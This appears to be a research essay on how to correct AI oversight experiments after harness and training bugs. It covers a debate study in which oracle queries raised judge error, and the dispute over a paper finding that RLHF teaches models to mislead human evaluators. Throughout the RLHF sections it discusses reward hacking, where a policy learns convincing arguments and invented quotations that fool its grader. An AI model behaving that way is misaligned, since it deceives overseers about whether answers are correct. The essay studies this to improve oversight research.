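The table arm doesn't show which aspect of the conversation matters, because it changes several things together. The judge no longer sees the questions as its own, reads no intermediate reasoning, and gets all the answers at once. Two further arms could separate these changes. One would give the judge the table at the end of its original conversation, and the other would give a new judge the full conversation, presented as somebody else's. If the harm comes from commitment to earlier questions, it should persist in the first arm and fade in the second.

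This was also follow-up work, which the team designed already knowing that some harm remained after the repair. The next phase's comparison of ways to package the evidence did not clearly confirm the result.

### Two bugs need four arms

Before the run, the team planned that if the effect collapsed, it would report how much each bug had contributed. Its update gives only a combined figure for the two oracle bugs. Separating their contributions takes more experimental arms than one might expect.

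Take an invented study in which the oracle's effect on judge error, measured against judges with no queries, depends on which bugs are present:

| Bugs in the harness | Rise in judge error |
|---|---|
| Neither | 3 points |
| Miscoding only | 5 points |
| Garbling only | 4 points |
| Both | 9 points |

Together the bugs add 6 points to the effect, but the share attributed to each depends on which is repaired first, even when the subtraction is done correctly. Repairing the miscoding first reduces the effect from 9 to 4, and repairing the garbling then reduces it to 3, which attributes 5 points to the miscoding and 1 to the garbling. Repairing the garbling first reduces the effect from 9 to 5, and repairing the miscoding then reduces it to 3, which attributes 4 points to the garbling and 2 to the miscoding.

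They disagree because the bugs interact. The miscoding alone adds 2 points and the garbling alone adds 1. The other 3 points appear only when both bugs are present, as would happen if garbled queries drew more "not addressed" replies for the miscoding to corrupt. Repairing either bug removes those 3 points, so whichever bug is repaired first is credited with all of them.

Adding bugs one at a time to clean code doesn't solve this, because it finds 2 + 1 = 3 points and misses the interaction. Removing them one at a time from the faulty code finds 5 + 4 = 9 points, which counts it twice. With all four arms, the interaction is easy to calculate:

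interaction = both − miscoding only − garbling only + neither = 9 − 5 − 4 + 3 = 3.

A common way to get one figure per bug is to average over the possible orders of repair. Here the miscoding gets (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5 points and the garbling gets (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, and the two add up to 6. In general, writing E for the effect with the bugs in the subscript, bug A's share is

½[(E_A − E_neither) + (E_both − E_B)].

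Game theorists call this the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. The shares always add up to the total and don't depend on the order of the fixes. But the method splits the interaction equally by convention, not because of anything measured in the code. Had the team caught only the miscoding, the effect would have been 4 points, as the garbling-only arm shows. A report should give all four numbers first, then the averaged shares.

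Ballı's repair changed the token limit and the writing prompt together, so it covers only two of the four combinations. The missing runs are the old prompt with a 300-token limit and the new prompt with a five-token limit. The longer limit alone would probably have fixed most items, since opening with "Of course" matters little when a full answer follows.

The number of arms doubles with each bug, so three bugs need eight arms and five need 32. It is usually better to group bugs that affect the same channel and replay them together. Restoring a bug in code that the no-query arm also runs can change the baseline. For example, fixing a verdict parser may lower the error in every arm, in which case the replay needs one no-query arm with the old parser and another with the new one.

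Interactions are also hard to measure precisely. With 318 independent debates per arm and error rates around 7%, each arm has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The interaction combines four arms, which doubles the standard error to about 2.9 points. The 3-point interaction in the example would be barely larger than that, though comparing the arms debate by debate would reduce the standard error somewhat.

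### Pairing and resampling by question

Since every arm judges the same debates, the natural comparison is debate by debate. If n debates appear in both arms, b of them go wrong only in the treatment arm and c go wrong only in the control arm, then

difference = (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Debates with the same outcome in both arms cancel out, so only those with different outcomes affect the comparison. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* uses this kind of comparison. It challenged Qwen's correct answers to 159 questions in several ways, and 79 answers flipped after "Are you sure?" and 60 after an emotional appeal. Treated as two separate samples, those counts give p of about 0.03. But both messages were tested on the same questions, and 32 answers flipped only after "Are you sure?" while 13 flipped only after the emotional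 appeal. If the two messages were equally effective, each of those 45 answers would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.007. The paper multiplies each p-value by six because it makes six comparisons per model, which gives 0.04. Without the pairing, the corrected p-value would have been about 0.19.

Pairing helps less when mistakes are rare. The 70B judge in the Selvarath pilot made 6 mistakes with no queries and 30 with two queries. If the two conditions are treated as separate samples, the 7.5-point difference has a standard error of 1.8 points. The paired standard error would be 1.5 points if all six no-query mistakes recurred among the 30, and 1.8 points if none did.

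These calculations wrongly treat the 318 debates as independent. There are three debates for each question, and a question with a confusing wrong answer may mislead the judge in all three. If outcomes on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, a standard formula divides the sample size by 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 2. The 318 debates are then equivalent to 159 independent ones, and the confidence interval should be about 1.4 times as wide.

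Researchers can avoid estimating the correlation by resampling whole questions, a method known as the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 106 questions at random from the 106, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each question drawn, keep all of its debates and all of their verdicts in every arm.
3. Calculate the effect from this new set.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

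This keeps related verdicts together and preserves the pairing between arms. It doesn't account for variation from the choice of worlds, because every resample uses the same three worlds, and three are too few to resample usefully.

Judging each debate more often therefore also has limited value, because it reduces only the variance from the judge's own randomness, not the variance from differences between questions. If these two sources contribute equally to the variance of the estimate, tripling the judgments per question cuts that variance by a third, while tripling the number of questions cuts it by two-thirds.

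### How uncertain "about half" is

The bugs' contribution in points is simply the replay error minus the clean error, because the no-query baseline cancels. Their *share* of the effect is less stable. With R, C and N for judge error in the replay, clean and no-query arms,

share = (R − C)/(R − N).

The denominator is itself an estimate, and when it happens to come out small the share swings widely.

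Manifund's two intervals give a rough idea of the uncertainty for the Selvarath bugs. They imply standard errors of about 1.4 points for the pilot estimate of 7.2 points and 1.2 points for the clean estimate of 3.4. If the estimates are independent, the 3.8 points that disappeared have a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.4, and the share that disappeared ranges from about 3% to 85%. The estimates come from the same debates, so their errors are probably somewhat positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the share ranges from about 22% to 82%.

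A bootstrap of the replay data would give a better interval. Each time, it would compute R, C and N from the same resampled questions and calculate the share from those values. Until someone publishes that interval, "about half" is the best single guess, but a third or two-thirds would fit the published figures nearly as well.

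## Rerunning the experiment when the bug shaped the material

Replaying a bug on stored transcripts works only when the transcripts themselves are sound. If the bug changed what the debaters read, or what a model learned in training, fixing the judging code won't correct the text that the judges saw. Researchers then have to generate new debate speeches or, if the bug affected training, retrain the model. Retraining costs much more and adds variation of its own.

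The best-documented case comes from outside debate. Wen and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024; ICLR 2025) that RLHF, a standard training method, made models more convincing to human evaluators without making them more accurate. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (2026) that major bugs in the training code may explain much of this. They retrained a model in one of the paper's settings and got the opposite result.

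### What the paper measured

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The model being trained, called the policy, then writes many answers. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A policy that raises its score without doing the task any better is reward hacking.

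Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, the policy read a story from QuALITY, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. They trained the policy once with a reward model built for this task and, separately, with one built from people's general preferences between chatbot answers. The second task used programming problems from APPS, and the reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

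People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 evaluators on the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question, with the story on the screen. Ten experienced programmers judged the code and took about nine minutes per program.

The main measure was the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right. It rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task and 18.3 on the programming task. The paper's abstract gives these increases as percentages, but the programming rate went from 29.6% to 47.9%, which is a relative increase of 62%.

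Wen and colleagues checked the human side of the experiment carefully, but these checks could not expose a fault in the training. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading set-ups and for 90% in programming, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. The programmers also spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it.

They had one check on the training, which was to reward the policy for actually being correct. Its accuracy rose, and they took this as a sign that their implementation worked. This was a sensible test of the learning algorithm, but it bypassed the reward model, so it couldn't show whether the reward model was receiving the right information.

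### What the policy and the reward model could not see

Chandna and colleagues originally wanted to build on the paper. They ran its code on the reading task with the general reward model and reproduced the training result, in which reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. Then they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Wen and colleagues hadn't known that the starting model they released already answered B to 88.5% of questions.

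The team could not see this from accuracy alone, because a model can score 50% whether the questions are too hard for it or it is ignoring them. Counting the letters distinguished the two cases and led the team to check the code.

They found that the policy and the reward model each lacked information. The code cut off the policy's copy of each story at 482 tokens. Some cutting was unavoidable, because many of the stories are longer than the 4,096 tokens that Llama 2, the base model, can take in, but the code's limit was less than an eighth of that.

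Both reward models scored the policy using prompts that contained the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the story. The task-specific reward model was also trained on prompts with the same contents.

To measure the effect of the cut, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story. Using the full version, GPT-4o correctly answered 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions. It was then asked whether the shortened version was enough to establish the answer unambiguously, and judged it insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. These estimates rest on one model's judgments, and "unambiguously" is a strict standard, since an opening page can make one answer likelier without proving it. Still, even a large error in the estimates would leave most questions unanswerable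 from the shortened version.

If the policy gets the answerable 12% right and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is 56%. Better training can't raise this unless the wording of the options hints at the right answer, because the policy has no other evidence for the remaining 88%. Even then, the gain would be small. Wen and colleagues' run with the accurate reward suggests that this may happen, assuming it used the same shortened stories.

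The missing story in the reward model's prompt is a separate problem that affects even the questions the policy could answer. Without the story, the reward model can't reliably score true answers above false ones, except where the false ones sound implausible. It can still score how good an argument sounds, so training pushes the policy towards better-sounding arguments, whichever answer they support. Wen and colleagues saw their models invent quotations both before and after training, and evaluators found the later ones more convincing.

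### What happened after the repairs

Giving both models the full story required a longer context window, so Chandna and colleagues replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts 128,000 tokens. They also changed the policy's prompt to require reasoning before the answer, where the original had asked for the answer first, and gave the reward model instructions similar to those Khan and colleagues used for their judges.

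| Training run | Base model and prompts | Story shown to policy | Story shown to reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, answer first | Shortened | None | About 52% to about 50% |
| Reproduction | The same | Shortened | None | Fell slightly |
| New model and prompts only | Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning first | Shortened | None | Stayed close to chance |
| New model, new prompts and bug fixes | Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning first | Full | Full | 49% to 72% |

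With the newer model and prompts but the old faults, the policy still learned almost nothing about the right answers, though its accuracy no longer fell. Adding the full story reversed the original result, and the policy's accuracy rose along with its reward.

The third run restores the faults inside the new set-up, like the bug replay in the Selvarath study. Comparing it with the fourth run isolates the effect of the missing text, which was about 20 points of accuracy. Without the third run, a sceptic could have attributed the whole improvement to a better base model.

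The starting accuracy of the last run is uncertain. Chandna and colleagues report a rise from 49% to 72% in a note and from 36% to 70% in an appendix, and don't reconcile the two. The 36% figure may reflect unfinished replies, since the policy sometimes reached its length limit while still reasoning. If unfinished replies count as wrong and finished ones are guesses that are right half the time, about 28% of replies were unfinished. Learning to finish would then account for the rise only up to 50%, and the last 20 points or so have to come from choosing better answers.

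The reruns show less clearly where the reward hacking came from. Chandna and colleagues write that it was "entirely due to" the missing text, but their third run contradicts this. The reward hacking, which they define as rising reward with falling accuracy, had already disappeared in that run, although the text was still missing. Elsewhere they acknowledge that the change of model or prompts could have removed it, and say that either explanation would make the original finding fragile.

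That is fair, but the definition relies heavily on a fall in accuracy of about two points in the original. If otherwise identical training runs typically differ by a few points, nobody can tell a slight fall from no change. A rise of more than 20 points is much less likely to be random variation. A policy whose reward climbs while its accuracy stays at chance is also close to what Wen and colleagues were worried about, since it gets better at pleasing its grader but not at the task.

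The prompt changes may not have been minor either. The new reward-model prompt describes labels that show which quotations appear in the story. If the code applied those labels in the third run, the reward model could penalise invented quotations without seeing the story, which would remove one of the main ways to mislead it.

Chandna and colleagues also fixed two faults at once, since both the policy and the reward model had been seeing shortened stories. Two runs are missing that would separate the effects, one showing the full story only to the policy and the other only to the reward model. The run with an informed policy and an uninformed reward model matters most, because it resembles a capable model whose raters don't have time to check its work. If accuracy rose there too, the policy's shortened stories were the main problem. If the policy instead learned to argue well for answers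 it could have known were wrong, Wen and colleagues' conclusion would still hold after the repair.

### What nobody has retested

Nobody showed the repaired model's arguments to people, so the 24.1-point rise hasn't been retested directly. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model which hasn't learned to fool its reward model is unlikely to fool people. That is plausible, but the false positive rate covers only wrong answers, so it can rise while accuracy improves. Suppose a model goes from 50 wrong answers in 100 to 28, and evaluators accept 40% of the wrong ones before training and 60% after. They would accept about 17 wrong answers instead of 20. The model would be more useful overall, even though its wrong answers would be more misleading.

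The closest evidence is Wen and colleagues' run with the accurate reward. People judged 160 of the original 250 questions, and false positives rose much less than with the flawed rewards. This supports the idea that a better-informed reward would have produced a less misleading model. But the accurate reward gave no credit for the argument, so the explanations on the reading task stayed unconvincing. A reward model that can see the story and also scores the argument might teach the policy both to answer correctly and to argue convincingly.

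A human retest would be fairly small. Judging 250 questions once for each of two models, at three minutes per judgment, would take 25 hours, plus the time to recruit and train evaluators.

On the programming task, Chandna and colleagues inspected the code but did no retraining. The policy could read at most 384 tokens of each problem and write at most 384 tokens of program. To see how many problems were too long, they put a marker at the end of each one, cut the problem to 384 tokens, and checked whether the marker was still there. They report the share of shortened problems as roughly 30% in one place and about 35% in another.

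The output limit could also matter because penalizing programs that run over it could train the policy to write dense code, which is harder for people to check. Wen and colleagues did find that wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow after training. But the reward came from running tests, so it was still somewhat tied to correctness, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming effect. The 18.3-point rise is therefore more reliable than the reading result.

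They also didn't rerun the reading task with the task-specific reward model, though it had the same gap. They object to this paper as evidence of how often ordinary RLHF rewards models for misleading people. They agree that training a model to win approval can do this, which they think is clearly true in theory and has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

### The reply from Wen and colleagues

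Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because they wanted to know what happens when supervision is imperfect. They never prompted or trained the model to deceive people, or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They argued that the study was still about unintended deception even though the reward could be gamed, because real preference models can be gamed too.

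Wen and colleagues said they withheld the story from the reward model because real raters can't check a long article in the time they have, and because earlier debate studies also hid the story from the judge. Chandna and colleagues answer that the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments had other help, including an opposing debater and a tool for verifying quotations. Wen and colleagues' own evaluators had the story, though only for three minutes, and could at least look up a quotation, so a reward model without the story is a poor stand-in for them.

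The paper may have partly disclosed this choice, although Chandna and colleagues say it never mentions the shortened stories or the limited information. An appendix table lists the task-specific reward model's inputs as the question, the answer options, and the policy's answer and argument, with no story. But the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy did get part of it, so a reader could easily assume the table is abbreviated.

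Shortening the stories made seven in eight questions unanswerable. The reply is that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. Both may be true, but cutting the occasional long prompt is very different, and a company that made most of its questions unanswerable would be wasting its training budget. Chandna and colleagues add that Llama 3.1 came out a couple of months before the paper, but it seems a little unfair to expect a team with a human study to run to switch models that late. A longer excerpt or shorter stories would have helped without changing the model.

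Withholding the story from the reward model looks like a design choice that the paper should have explained. The shortened stories look like a bug, or at least an accident, because the reply defends truncation as normal but doesn't say that anyone meant the policy to be unable to answer. Wen and colleagues stand by their claim but accept that people can disagree about where unintended deception begins. A narrower version of the reading result is still interesting, namely that a model learns to sound right when it can't find the answer and the model grading it can't check.

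### Debaters who knew the opponent's case

The Selvarath study had a smaller problem of the same kind. Its pilot debaters knew each other's cases in advance. Manifund doesn't explain how this happened, but the question format may have allowed it. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* shows that each assigned answer included reasons as well as a conclusion. A debater that saw both answers would already have had a summary of the other side's case.

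Re-judging the transcripts with a clean oracle did not fix this problem. Deleting the suspicious sentences wouldn't have fixed it either, because advance knowledge can also affect which points a debater leaves out, and nobody knows what the debater would have written without that knowledge.

So the team generated every debate again for the second phase, producing 492 new transcripts with blind openings, in which each side wrote its first speech without knowing the other's case. With two oracle queries, judge error rose by 3.9 points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.7), an estimate that predates a correction for answer position. The clean re-judging of the old debates had found a rise of 3.4 points.

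The similarity suggests that the leak didn't create the effect, but it doesn't show how much the leak contributed, because the second phase also used a different set of judges and added a second debater model, Qwen3.7-Plus. Measuring the leak's contribution would take two new sets of debates from the same models on the same questions, one with the leak and one without. Each set would need several debates per question, because the sets would also differ by chance.

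### Choosing what to redo

The rule is to find the earliest step that the bug affected, then redo that step and everything after it.

| Earliest thing the bug affected | What to redo | Cost in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's prompt or the oracle's replies | Judge the stored debates again | $182 for 11,330 judgments in the Selvarath re-judging |
| A debater's prompt or speech | Generate new debates and judge them | About $181 for the whole second phase of Selvarath, with 22,140 judgments |
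| The policy's or reward model's training | Retrain, generate new outputs and evaluate them | Eight A100 GPUs for about three days per run, plus any human evaluation |

If the bug affected only the reading or scoring of verdicts, rescoring the stored replies is enough and costs almost nothing.

Researchers can often find the earliest affected step by rebuilding the stored prompts with the repaired code. If a debater's rebuilt prompt matches the logged one exactly, the bug didn't affect that speech through its prompt. If the prompts differ, that speech and every later one in the debate need replacing, because later speakers respond to earlier ones. Researchers can regenerate only the affected debates, provided they choose them by comparing prompts, not verdicts.

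Regenerating debates can cost about as much as re-judging them, because an oversight study usually has far more judgments than speeches. The 492 Selvarath debates had six speeches each, or about 3,000 in total, and the team reused the debates in the third phase for another 9,840 judgments. The old transcripts are still the better choice when only the judging code was at fault, because they hold the speeches fixed. But the few dollars saved don't justify keeping speeches that are in serious doubt.

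Rerunning only part of an experiment is harder when it involves training a model. A shortened training example affects the weights the model uses on every later question, so removing the shortened problems from the test set wouldn't remove their influence. Each condition also needs several training runs, because testing one model on more questions gives a more precise figure for that model but doesn't show how another run would have turned out.

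One run in the reading experiment takes 576 GPU-hours, or about $1,150 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. Separating the two faults takes four conditions, and three runs of each would cost nearly $14,000 and take 36 days on a single eight-GPU machine. Chandna and colleagues could do only one run at a time and often waited days for the hardware, which partly explains why they left out some comparisons.

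A smaller test can show whether retraining is likely to help. Researchers can have the reward model score stored arguments for right and wrong answers, with and without the relevant passage from the story. If adding the passage raises the scores for right answers relative to wrong ones, leaving the story out probably damaged the training, and a new run is worthwhile. If the scores hardly change, adding the story to the prompt won't be enough, and researchers would need to replace the reward model before retraining the policy.

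## Correcting an analysis when part of the design was never run

The second phase of the Selvarath study had a bug that re-judging old verdicts could not repair. The protocol called for mirrored sides, with the correct answer as A in one judgment and B in the other, but nobody had written the code to swap them. Each judge therefore decided each case twice with the answers in the same order.

The phase's main result, that judge error rose 3.9 percentage points with two oracle queries (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.7), was thus based on half of the planned design. According to Manifund, the team issued a correction ten days after the phase finished.

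The team could either collect the missing half or work out how much it might have changed the result. Collecting it would have taken about 11,070 judgments and cost about $86 at the phase's average price, and would have replaced most of the reasoning below with data. Maiorino reports no such run, and the team instead reanalysed the verdicts it already had.

### Why the side-bias gate missed the bug

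The plan included a gate for side bias (the team's name for position bias). When each debate is judged twice with the sides swapped, a judge that always picks A is right once and wrong once, which is easy to spot. If the sides aren't swapped, the same judge gives the same verdict both times and looks consistent.

*MEDit-Bench* (2026), a test of AI video editing, shows that a judge can be consistent across repeated runs but not when the order is swapped. A model judge compared videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. Across three runs in the same order, its verdicts agreed 83–87% of the time. But the human video won 55.6% of comparisons when it came first and 20.2% when it came second. Repeating the comparisons in one order would not have revealed this 35-point difference.

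*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders and found that verdicts failed to reverse properly 25% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B. Some of those failures are ordinary randomness, so researchers learn most if they also repeat some judgments in the same order and compare how often verdicts are inconsistent with and without the swap.

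Counting how often each position held the correct answer wouldn't have exposed the Selvarath bug either. The analysis had 246 units, each a combination of a question and a debate number, and the correct answer was A in 128 and B in 118, which looks balanced. The check has to be done within each pair of replicates, where the correct answer should be A in one replicate and B in the other.

### Why 3.9 and 4.56 are different quantities

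The team set the rules for its reanalysis before calculating any result by side. But it already knew the overall result was positive, so the reanalysis isn't equivalent to the original plan.

The analysis used side standardisation, which calculates the effect separately for each position of the correct answer and then averages the two with equal weight. The two queries raised judge error by 1.44 points when the correct answer was A and by 7.68 points when it was B. The average is 4.56 points, with a 95% interval from 2.89 to 6.25.

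The side gap of 6.24 points is unlikely to be chance. The interval around the average implies a standard error of about 0.86 points. If the two sides are independent, the gap has twice that standard error, about 1.7 points, so it is more than three standard errors from zero. One guess is that the queries make a judge less certain and it then defaults to A, which would cause more errors when the correct answer is B. The study might have reported a rise of about 1.4 points if the harness had always put the correct answer first, and about 7.7 points if it had always put it second.

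About half a point of the rise from 3.94 (the unrounded headline) to 4.56 comes from how the reanalysis weights debates. Correcting for the uneven sides adds only 0.13 points, since weighting the two side figures 128 to 118, as in the actual data, gives 4.43. The original figure gives each of the 246 units the same weight. The reanalysis first averages debates on the same question and side, then gives each of the three fictional worlds a third of the total, so a debate counts for more if its world has fewer questions.

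The two numbers therefore have different estimands, so both can be right and neither corrects the other. An estimand is the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) adapts the idea from clinical trials and recommends defining the estimand as part of any evaluation. Here, 3.94 is the estimate of how much queries raised error over these debates, in the positions they happened to have, and 4.56 is the estimate when sides and worlds count equally.

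The protocol had specified yet another quantity, the effect on each debate averaged over both positions. Reading 4.56 as that effect requires assuming that debates where A was correct resemble those where B was correct. The two sets didn't cover all the same questions, because for 19 questions the correct answer was in the same position in every debate. The team also compared the two sets within questions, which avoids this mismatch, and the result was in the same direction.

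*A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) warns that researchers sometimes change the estimand to one they can identify from the data. Side standardisation carries that risk, because it gives a precise answer to a slightly different question from the planned one. Partial identification instead keeps the original question and determines which answers are compatible with the data and stated assumptions.

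### What the interval leaves out

The intervals around both figures come from resampling whole questions. Each resample uses only existing verdicts, none of which shows what a judge would have decided on the same debate with the answers swapped. More resamples, or more repeats in the same order, would not supply that information.

The planned estimate is simply the average of two halves:

mirrored effect = (observed effect + missing effect) / 2 = (3.94 + m) / 2,

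where m is the average effect the missing judgments would have shown. For the mirrored effect to be zero, m would have to be −3.94. In other words, two queries would have to help judges in the missing half about as much as they hurt them in the half that ran.

With no assumptions, m could be anything from −100 to +100 points, and the mirrored effect anything from −48 to +52. Kline and Masten (2025), in *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, make the same kind of calculation for experiments in which each unit receives only one of two treatments. In their example, six units have outcomes between 0 and 1, and half of the possible outcomes are unobserved, so the average treatment effect could be anywhere from −1/6 to 5/6. Random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups likely to be similar but can't guarantee it, so narrowing the range always requires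 some assumption about the missing values.

### Kawasaki's bounds

Maiorino had asked readers to scrutinise the reanalysis. Satoshi Kawasaki responded in a comment, using the project's archived results to work out how the answer depends on two such assumptions. He disclosed that AI assistants had helped check his source and arithmetic.

Suppose first that position changes the effect by the same amount on every debate. Call that amount κ, the effect when the correct answer is B minus the effect when it is A. Each of the 128 units with A would have shown κ more if swapped, and each of the 118 with B would have shown κ less. Only half of each change enters the mirrored average, so

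mirrored effect = 3.94 + (128κ − 118κ) / (2 × 246) = 3.94 + 5κ/246.

Most of κ cancels because the sides were nearly even. If κ were equal to the observed gap of 6.24 points, the estimate would move only to 4.07.

The data also limit κ, since no effect can exceed 100 points. The effect averaged 1.44 when the correct answer was A, and adding κ can't take it above 100, so κ is at most 98.56. The effect averaged 7.68 when the correct answer was B, and subtracting κ can't take it above 100, so κ is at least −92.32. Putting these limits into the formula gives a mirrored effect between +2.06 and +5.94. This range for the point estimate covers even absurd values of κ, but it doesn't account for sampling error.

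Taken literally, the assumption is surely false. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how often 16 model judges changed their verdicts when the order changed. On a harder benchmark, three judges became at least 2.4 times as inconsistent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more consistent. Position effects also differ greatly between judges, as they do between Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in *BayesJudge*.

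But the formula also works under a weaker assumption. Differences between judges don't matter much here, because the same four judges decided every debate. Differences between debates don't matter either, provided that κ has the same average among the 128 units as among the 118. A coin toss for each unit would make that likely. Maiorino doesn't describe how the harness chose positions, but the counts look like what coin tosses would produce. If the 246 units are 82 questions with three debates each, as in the pilot, coin tosses would put the correct answer in the same position in all three debates for about 20 questions, and this happened for 19.

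Kawasaki's second calculation drops the idea that debates respond alike and only limits how much each one can respond. If swapping the answers changes the effect on any debate by at most K points, the missing effect is at worst 3.94 − K, so

mirrored effect ≥ 3.94 − K/2.

This reaches zero at K = 7.88. To allow for sampling error as well, Kawasaki subtracts K/2 from the lower confidence limit of 2.24, and the result reaches zero at K = 4.47. These bounds are cautious. If K is above 7.88, the effect is no longer guaranteed to be positive, but this doesn't show that it could be negative.

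Relying on the 7.88 requires assuming only that the missing effects are no more than 7.88 points lower on average. It would be hard to believe that position never changes the effect on any single debate by more than that. With four judges, two debater models and two replicates, each debate's effect rests on about 16 verdicts per condition, so one changed verdict moves it by about 6 points. The 4.47 requires a tighter version of the assumption about the average, plus everything the original interval assumed, including that questions are independent draws and that the result concerns only these three worlds and four judges. The argument that position hardly matters can't support the 4.47, since the gap between the two sides was already 6.24.

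The worst case behind both figures is also rather strange, since it requires nearly every debate to have landed, by bad luck, in the position where queries did the most harm. If positions were assigned by coin toss, and swapping the answers typically changes a debate's effect by 30 points in either direction, the mirrored estimate would differ from 3.94 by a random amount with a standard deviation of 30/(2√246), or about 1 point. It would then usually fall between 2 and 6. The resampling interval already reflects some of this variation, because the resampled debates landed in different positions.

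Kline and Masten formalize this idea by using the known odds of each assignment to decide how large an imbalance to allow for. In one application with ten units, the conclusion that the effect isn't negative holds for an imbalance of up to 12.9, and random assignment had at least a 65% chance of keeping the imbalance below that. The Selvarath sample is much larger, so the same method would probably give a stronger result, but only if the project's code confirms that the positions were random. On the evidence so far, two queries probably raised error in these debates, though the increase could easily be 2 points or 6.

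### Phase 3

The third phase reused the 492 debates with two judges, Qwen3.8 and Llama 3.3 70B, and query budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8. The 9,840 planned judgments are two for each combination of debate, judge and budget, the number needed for mirrored sides.

One query raised judge error by 3.8 points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.8), according to Manifund. Most of the rise came from Qwen3.8, at 5.3 points (2.5 to 8.2), while Llama's 2.3-point rise could have been chance. These results don't establish that the judges differ, because the 3-point difference between them has a standard error of about 2 if their errors are roughly independent.

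Phase 3 supports the Phase 2 result, though it does not exactly confirm it. It tested the same debates after the team knew about the missing swap, but the main Phase 2 result was for a budget of two queries, and Maiorino reports a Phase 3 figure only for a budget of one. The plan had included comparing each of the four budgets with no queries. The other three results would show whether the one-query result was typical or the most striking of the four.

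### The final phase and its query filter

For the last experiment, the team wrote new fictional worlds and 1,070 questions, with one debate per question. Claude Sonnet 5.5 argued the honest side against the stronger Claude Fable 5.1. The team adopted this unequal pairing after finding too few errors in its canary. Seven judges, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, decided each debate under six conditions, and Claude Opus 5.5 was the oracle.

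| Queries offered | Judge error | Change from no queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.34% | – |
| 1 | 5.11% | +0.77 points (95% interval 0.43 to 1.10) |
| 2 | 4.55% | +0.21 points, not established |
| 6 | 4.29% | −0.05 points |

The one-query result passed the registered test, with p = 0.0002 after correction for multiple comparisons. Error rises slightly to a peak at one query, then falls back as the budget grows. The team had decided in advance to look for a peak of 1.5 points, and the data rule out one that large, at least with the query filter working as it did.

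Haiku was wrong 21% of the time without queries and the other judges between 0.2% and 2.9%, so Haiku alone made about two-thirds of the errors in that condition. The average rise of 0.77 points could come from small increases in many judges or from an increase of about 5 points in Haiku. Six of the seven judges did worse with one query, which is evidence against Haiku accounting for the whole rise. But if each judge independently had an even chance of doing better or worse, at least six would do worse about 6% of the time. Results by answer position would also help distinguish these explanations, because Haiku strongly preferred second answers in *BayesJudge*.

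The more serious problem was the filter, a classifier meant to stop judges from asking the oracle which answer was correct. A judge that can ask this isn't overseeing a debate. The classifier failed its agreement check, which tested whether its decisions could be trusted. Before calculating any results, the team audited 840 sessions (each one judge deciding one debate under one condition) and found that about one in ten of the queries the filter had let through broke the rule or possibly did.

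Before seeing results, the team had also specified a worst-case check, which was meant to find how many verdicts the bad queries would need to have flipped for the peak to disappear. The result was about 0.25% of sessions, but Manifund doesn't specify which sessions. Each condition had 7,490 sessions, and the one-query condition produced about 58 more wrong verdicts than the condition without queries. If the 0.25% refers to one-query sessions, it is about 19 verdicts. Removing those would leave a rise of roughly 0.5 points, so "disappear" would presumably mean that the peak fails a statistical test. If it refers to all sessions with queries, it is about 56 verdicts, almost the entire difference.

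Any small effect depends on few verdicts, so a quarter of one per cent is less alarming than it sounds. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, found that removing 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, could change which model ranked first. It is more useful to compare the figure with the share of verdicts in doubt. If one session in ten contained a bad query, flipping the verdict the wrong way in only one in 40 of those sessions would make the peak disappear, and the check can't rule that out.

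The worst case assumes that bad queries turned right verdicts into wrong ones. This could happen if the oracle gave misleading answers to badly framed questions, but it seems less likely than the opposite, because a query that simply asks for the answer should usually help the judge. Such queries would lower error in the one-query condition and hide part of the peak, so a working filter might have produced a larger effect. The data therefore don't rule out a 1.5-point peak with a working filter.

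Reading the relevant sessions would help more than further calculation. Huang and colleagues' method identifies the votes on which a ranking depends so that someone can inspect them. The Selvarath equivalents are the sessions in which a judge was right with no queries, wrong with one, and asked something the filter should have blocked. There are probably few enough to read in a day or two.

### Why the estimates shrank

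The estimated harm fell as the bugs were removed one by one, but most steps also changed several other things, so the bug fixes may not explain the whole fall.

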